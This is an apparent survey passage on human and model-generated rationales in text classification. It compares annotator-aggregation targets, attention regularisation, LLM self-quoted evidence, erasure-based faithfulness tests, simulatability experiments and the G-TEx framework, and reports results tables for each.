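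Another option is to average the marks, so that a word marked by two of three people gets a target of 0.67. *Disagreeing Rationales* compares this with majority vote, using a method that trains BERT's attention to match the human marks. The averaged variants also average the labels, and the table shows the one with the higher token F1. Label distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the annotators' votes, and lower is better.

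| Dataset and training target | Label accuracy | Label distance | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, majority vote | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| English, averaged | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.681 | 0.406 | −0.033 |
| Portuguese, majority vote | 0.904 | 0.061 | 0.745 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| Portuguese, averaged | 0.909 | 0.048 | 0.655 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

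The paper concludes that averaged and other less strict targets generally do better. For this method, the only clear benefit on both datasets is that the classifier's probabilities are closer to the annotators' votes. In Portuguese, where the annotators agreed more, majority vote gave better rationales on all three measures. All the results come from a single random seed.

The immigration post shows the limits of averaging. The classifier trained on majority votes selected the six majority words and predicted "hate speech". The one trained on averages selected all nine words, so its rationale covered everyone's reasons. But it gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7, although only one annotator in three had chosen that label.

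People still disagree when they rate finished rationales instead of marking their own. Five people rated the rationales for 40 English posts on a scale of 1 to 5. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4. The insult is implied, and the raters disagreed about whether words like "bring" and "real women" explained the label.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* also used HateXplain and compared the words that at least one annotator marked with those that all of them marked. The larger set had better sufficiency with all four classifiers tested and usually helped more in training. The words that only some annotators marked may therefore carry evidence, although a larger set also keeps more of the post, which tends to improve sufficiency whichever words it adds.

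### Whether training on human rationales closes the gap

If a classifier relies on poor evidence, developers could try to teach it to use the evidence that people mark. Metzner and colleagues tried this by adding each rationale to the training data as a short text with the same label as its report. As a control, they added an equal number of new reports instead. The table gives accuracy, then macro F1.

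| Training data | Standard version | Version with extra attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 / 0.567 | 0.900 / 0.597 |
| With 96,679 rationales added | 0.888 / 0.571 | 0.904 / 0.617 |
| With 96,679 new reports added | 0.903 / 0.611 | 0.908 / 0.625 |

The rationales helped a little, but the new reports helped more, so Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. Filtering out rationales with poor sufficiency scores did not consistently help. Small numbers of rationales had erratic effects. For kidney cancer, for example, the standard version's F1 was 0.521 without rationales, 0.554 with 500 per cancer site and 0.432 with 1,000. In an early trial, the researchers instead trained the network to predict which words the specialists had marked, and macro F1 fell from 0.547 to 0.525.

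Using 2,446 reports, the researchers also measured how much of the human rationale was among the words with the highest attention. Training on reports and rationales together gave the highest overlap. Adding new reports instead of rationales gave a similar overlap for word-level attention but a lower one for phrase-level attention. Much of the improvement in plausibility may therefore come from more training data of any kind.

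Another approach, attention regularisation, penalises the network when its attention differs from the human marks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tests this on 14 tasks from its six datasets, with four networks of 110 to 160 million parameters and three random seeds for each. Average label F1 improved on six tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. But the improvement was consistent across seeds on only about five of those tasks for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo.

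The largest benefit came when BERT had to recognise arguments on topics it had not seen in training. Its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Training with the human marks may have made BERT rely less on the vocabulary of particular topics. The same training did not help Pythia or GPT-Neo on this task.

Sufficiency was a poor guide to which rationales would help. The researchers had expected better predictions on texts whose rationales had good sufficiency scores, but they often found the opposite. On one task, the regularised BERT was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. This is partly due to the formula, which in this study uses the probability of the correct label. A poor score of 0.9 is possible only if the full text gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.9, so the prediction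 is right, while a good score of −0.9 is possible only if the full-text prediction is wrong.

Better accuracy does not show that a classifier has started to use the marked words. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested whether a classifier had. They trained a BigBird network on film review sentences from SST, with a penalty when one token-scoring method disagreed with the human rationales. They then scored its tokens with several other methods. If the network had come to rely on the marked words, those methods should show it too.

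The table gives results for ordinary training and for two kinds of guided training. Joint training adds the penalty to the usual loss, and in this table the penalty applied to attention in the top layer. Constrained training requires the penalty to stay below a low limit, and here it applied to attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. ALTI and DecompX also follow information through the layers, but neither was used in training. The last four columns give the area under the curve for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, where 50 is chance.

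| Training | Label F1, SST | Label F1, IMDB | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.2 | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 94.3 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Constrained, attention rollout | 91.1 | 89.2 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 |

Joint training made top-layer attention far more plausible but had little or no effect on the plausibility of the other methods. Ferreira and colleagues found that only the top layer had changed. The network had learned to produce the required attention weights there but still processed the text much as before. The same problem could affect the hate-speech results, because that study trained BERT's attention to match human marks and then used attention as the rationale.

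Joint training still improved average F1 on all four sets of reviews from outside SST, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Since the network had barely changed which words it relied on, greater reliance on the marked words probably did not cause this gain. Over 15 random seeds, joint training mainly reduced the number of runs that did badly on new kinds of reviews.

Constrained training changed what the network relied on, according to all four scoring methods, but it lowered F1 by 3.3 points on SST and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other reviews. Applying the constraint to input times gradient lowered F1 more. On full-length film reviews, it fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds.

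Accuracy may have fallen partly because the human rationales were incomplete. The rationales for SST came from a rule applied to people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, not from people marking the reasons for each label. Such a rule can miss words that matter only in combination with others. A network forced to concentrate on an incomplete set of words would lose accuracy even if those words were good evidence.

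## Studies of large language models that mark their own evidence

A large language model can classify text without training for the task. A user can paste in a film review and ask the model to say whether it is positive and quote the words it based its answer on. This requires no gradients, second network or human-marked examples, and it works even when a company offers the model only through an online interface.

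With a select-then-predict model, developers at least know which words the predictor received. A prompted model instead reads the whole text and generates its quotation. It calculates each token from all the preceding text, so it produces the label and the quotation in separate calculations. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that asking for an explanation runs the model again and doesn't reveal what happened in the earlier run. A model might label "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive because of "movie" and still quote "gorgeous", since people usually give such adjectives as reasons.

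### What a reader can check

A quotation still has one advantage over a free-text explanation, since readers can compare it with the source. Elbakian and Carton give an invented example in which a model removes a comment as a personal attack. A free-text explanation that the comment contains a swear word sounds reasonable, but the quoted sentence shows that the writer was praising a restaurant's barbecue.

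They therefore asked whether poor evidence is a sign of a wrong label. On WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments, GPT-4's quotations had an average F1 of 0.85 against the evidence humans marked when its label was right and 0.15 when it was wrong. On SciFact, where the task is to check scientific claims against abstracts, the figures were 0.76 and 0.11.

Much of this gap probably comes from how the scores are calculated. People mark nothing in a harmless comment, so a model that wrongly calls it an attack can't quote anything that matches. For GPT-4's wrong labels on WikiAttack, precision was 0.18 but recall was 0.92, as we would expect if there was usually no human evidence to miss. On MultiRC, where people marked evidence for each question, F1 fell only from 0.71 to 0.59.

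A quotation may also be good even if it misses the evidence that human annotators marked, because clinical-trial articles repeat their findings. GPT-4 had low recall on 50 of the Evidence Inference articles, but it still labelled 38 of them correctly after the researchers deleted the marked evidence.

### Evidence before the label or after it

A quotation can influence the model's label only if the model gives the quotation first, so that it becomes part of the input from which the model calculates the label. Even then, the quotation may not affect the label, because the full text is also in that input and the model may already be likely to give a particular label when it chooses what to quote.

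Elbakian and Carton tried both orders on samples of 300 texts. HealthFC consists of health claims with medical reviews or trial reports. Each cell gives label accuracy for GPT-4, then for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Dataset | No evidence requested | Label, then evidence | Evidence, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.893 / 0.892 | 0.897 / 0.885 | 0.861 / 0.874 |
| SciFact | 0.843 / 0.820 | 0.870 / 0.837 | 0.833 / 0.841 |
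| WikiAttack | 0.777 / 0.703 | 0.790 / 0.728 | 0.743 / 0.690 |
| HealthFC | 0.733 / 0.787 | 0.835 / 0.809 | 0.783 / 0.819 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.809 / 0.767 | 0.870 / 0.839 | 0.888 / 0.831 |

GPT-4 was more accurate with the label first on every dataset except Evidence Inference. For Gemini, the order made no significant difference.

Asking for evidence seems to help most on the longer documents in HealthFC and Evidence Inference, but part of this gain may come from how accuracy is calculated. When evidence comes first, the accuracy figures exclude responses without a valid quotation. GPT-4's accuracy of 0.888 on Evidence Inference, for example, is 159 correct labels out of 179 responses, and leaves out another 121 that had no valid quotation. If quoting fails more often on difficult articles, accuracy on the remaining ones will be higher even if asking for evidence has no effect.

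Accuracy also doesn't show whether evidence is more faithful when the model gives it before or after its prediction. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which tested written explanations, found no improvement in faithfulness when the model explained first. It suggests that the model may not have needed to reason first to do the task.

### Erasing the marked words and asking again

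The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the words that the model named and ask for the label again. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a version from a 2024 study by Madsen, Chandar and Reddy:

1. The model labels a text, such as "I hate waking up early", and names the most important word.
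2. A program replaces that word, perhaps "hate", with "[REDACTED]".
3. The model labels the altered text in a new session, where it cannot see its earlier answer.
4. The explanation counts as faithful if the label changes.

Doi and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama-2, and then trained them to name better words as evidence. For each training text, they erased each word in turn and used the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's label as the correct answer. The table shows the share of explanations that passed the test before and after this training.

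| Dataset | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.199 | 0.457 | 0.177 | 0.299 |
| AG News | 0.248 | 0.199 | 0.185 | 0.281 |

On a sample of 1,000 tweets, erasing the most influential word changed the smaller model's label in only 34.2% of cases, compared with 12.4% for the word the model itself had named. In most tweets, probably no single word would have passed the test, so the low scores before training do not mean that almost all the explanations were wrong.

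As in other erasure tests, the natural control is to erase an equal number of random words. Doi and colleagues kept the number of words equal in their main tests, but they compared trained models with untrained ones instead of comparing the effects of erasing named and random words. Training may have made the models more sensitive to any redaction, and testing the trained models with random words erased would show how much of the gain this explains.

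Longer word lists also change more labels. When the untrained smaller model could list any number of words, its score on tweets rose from 0.120 to 0.216.

This test is poorly suited to long texts, in which one word rarely decides the label. Another test asks the model to rewrite the text so that it would label it differently. Kalyvas and colleagues tried this with Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from one billion to over 70 billion parameters. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Each doubling in size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the success rate.

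The share of edits that fell on human-marked words also rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.78. But when the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the explanations became more plausible and less faithful, since the edits agreed better with human rationales but changed the label less often.

A successful rewrite shows that the edit was enough to change the label, but does not show that the original label depended on the edited words. Adding "I hated every minute" might turn a positive review negative without changing any of the original praise. Larger models may succeed more often simply because they write more convincing negative reviews. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that such rewrites can be faithful, but warned that users must check each one.

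Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) report in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that two faithfulness metrics for self-explanations can disagree substantially, so results here can also depend on the choice of test.

### What is lost without token probabilities

Many companies do not give users access to their models' internals. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that this rules out methods based on gradients or attention. If the interface also hides token probabilities, testers can't calculate sufficiency or comprehensiveness directly. They can see whether a label changes, but not whether the model's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.60.

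Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to state its confidence and score every word. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to every other word, with a stated confidence of 1.000. The word scores are round numbers with many ties. If the stated confidence is 1.000 both before and after a deletion, comprehensiveness is zero even if the model's real confidence fell slightly.

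By these measures, ChatGPT's explanations were about as faithful as those from LIME and from deleting one word at a time, although the methods often disagreed about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues concluded that the model's predictions were not fine-grained enough for such scores to mean much. The scores may therefore be similar only because the test could not distinguish the methods.

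Testers can instead estimate a probability by asking the model the same question many times with random sampling. With 100 answers, the standard error can be as high as 0.05, and each altered version of the text requires another 100 answers.

### Marked words compared with scores from inside the model

Researchers with access to the model can compare its quotations with scores calculated from its internals. Brandl and Eberle (2024) did this in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, which they later updated with newer models. They used versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and asked for rationales only when the model's label was correct.

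| Task | Average tokens | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film review sentences | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Checking climate claims against Wikipedia statements | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |
| Signs of forced labour in news articles: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Signs of forced labour in news articles: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |

The token counts are averages for each collection. Agreement was highest on the shortest texts, but length does not explain the rest of the pattern. The climate texts are much shorter than the news articles, yet the models agreed with people less on them than on overtime in the news articles. People agreed with one another only moderately on the climate texts (kappa 0.36). Overtime has clear keywords such as "hours", whereas abuse of vulnerability, also in the news articles, does not.

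To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked more and more tokens and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They compared the self-marked words with gradient scores and with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the tokens. When they masked the first 5–10% of tokens, the preference fell most with the self-marked words.

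However, the self-marked words had an unfair advantage. A model's list doesn't rank its words, so the researchers ordered them by searching for the removals with the largest effect. They didn't do this for the internal scores, which already ranked the words. When they masked the self-marked words in random order, the drop was smaller. The result shows that the models' lists contained influential words, but not that the models could identify them better than the internal methods did.

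The comparison with human rationales is fairer because the human rationales went through the same search. Overall, the models' rationales were at least as faithful as the human ones, especially for the first 10% of tokens.

The internal scores often ranked structural tokens highly, such as the marker that opens the text. That marker may be necessary for the model to process its input, but it doesn't help a reader understand why an article suggests forced labour.

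In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) scored the input words once for their influence on a model's answer and again for their influence on its written explanation. On multiple-choice questions, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with integrated gradients. With LIME, the average correlation differed by at most 0.011 between right and wrong answers, so a right answer was no sign that the explanation drew on the same words.

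### Predicting the model's answers

An explanation might also help people predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0. Some of the questions cannot be answered from the passages. The task is question answering rather than classification, but it allows a direct comparison between highlighted evidence and explanations that the model writes itself.

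The judge, GPT-5-mini, received one question and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. It repeated the prediction with an explanation of the first answer. For the highlights, the researchers measured how removing sentences and words changed the tested model's output, then put the most influential ones into a fixed phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the judge's exact-match accuracy.

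| Explanation | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Highlights rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

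Step-by-step reasoning helped the judge most, followed by the top sentence. A single word did not help, probably because it carries little information without its context. For Llama, a random sentence added only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence mattered.

These gains are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the judge's published prompts do not include the passage. An explanation that repeats part of the passage can therefore help the judge answer the second question, even if it reveals nothing about the model. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine. This detail was enough for the judge to correctly predict that the model would give no answer.

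A further experiment supports this interpretation. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama.

The results also depend on the judge. Adding the top word to the top sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama, even though it removed no information. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the top sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9.

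### G-TEx: using highlights to guide a written explanation

Highlights can also help a model write its explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, presents such methods as a way to combine the strengths of different kinds of explanation. One of them is G-TEx, which Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, built in four steps:

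1. Train a network to predict labels only.
2. Use its attention to find the most important tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans.
3. Link these tokens in a graph.
4. Add a layer that passes information along the links, and train the resulting network to write both a label and an explanation.

G-TEx was tested with two older networks, T5-large and BART-large, on tasks including e-SNLI and ComVE. In ComVE, the model has to find the statement that contradicts common sense. The test inserts random adjectives into the input. If an insertion changes the label, the new explanation should mention the inserted word. The table shows the percentage of all texts with at least one failure, so lower is better.

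| Method | e-SNLI, T5 | e-SNLI, BART | ComVE, T5 | ComVE, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.7 | 22.5 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Top tokens added to the input as text | 14.7 | 24.5 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| G-TEx, single tokens | 11.1 | 14.8 | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| G-TEx, pairs of tokens | 11.0 | 15.7 | 76.9 | 68.1 |
| G-TEx, pairs of spans | 10.1 | 14.6 | 76.4 | 63.8 |

All three kinds of highlight helped on e-SNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate. On ComVE, highlighting single tokens worked best, and T5 performed worse when trained with highlighted pairs than with ordinary training.

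The largest improvement, 12.2 percentage points for BART on ComVE with single tokens, came mostly from labels changing less often and is weak evidence of better explanations. A text can fail only if an insertion changes its label, and the published rates imply that this happened for about 77% of texts with ordinary training and 66% with G-TEx. Among those texts, the failure rate fell only from 91.1% to 87.9%. The explanations improved more on e-SNLI with T5, where the corresponding failure rate fell from 47.7% to 33.8%.

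Even there, the highlights come from the network trained in step 1, while the explanation accompanies the label from the network trained in step 4. If the two networks rely on different words, accurate highlights from one could lead the other to produce an unfaithful explanation.
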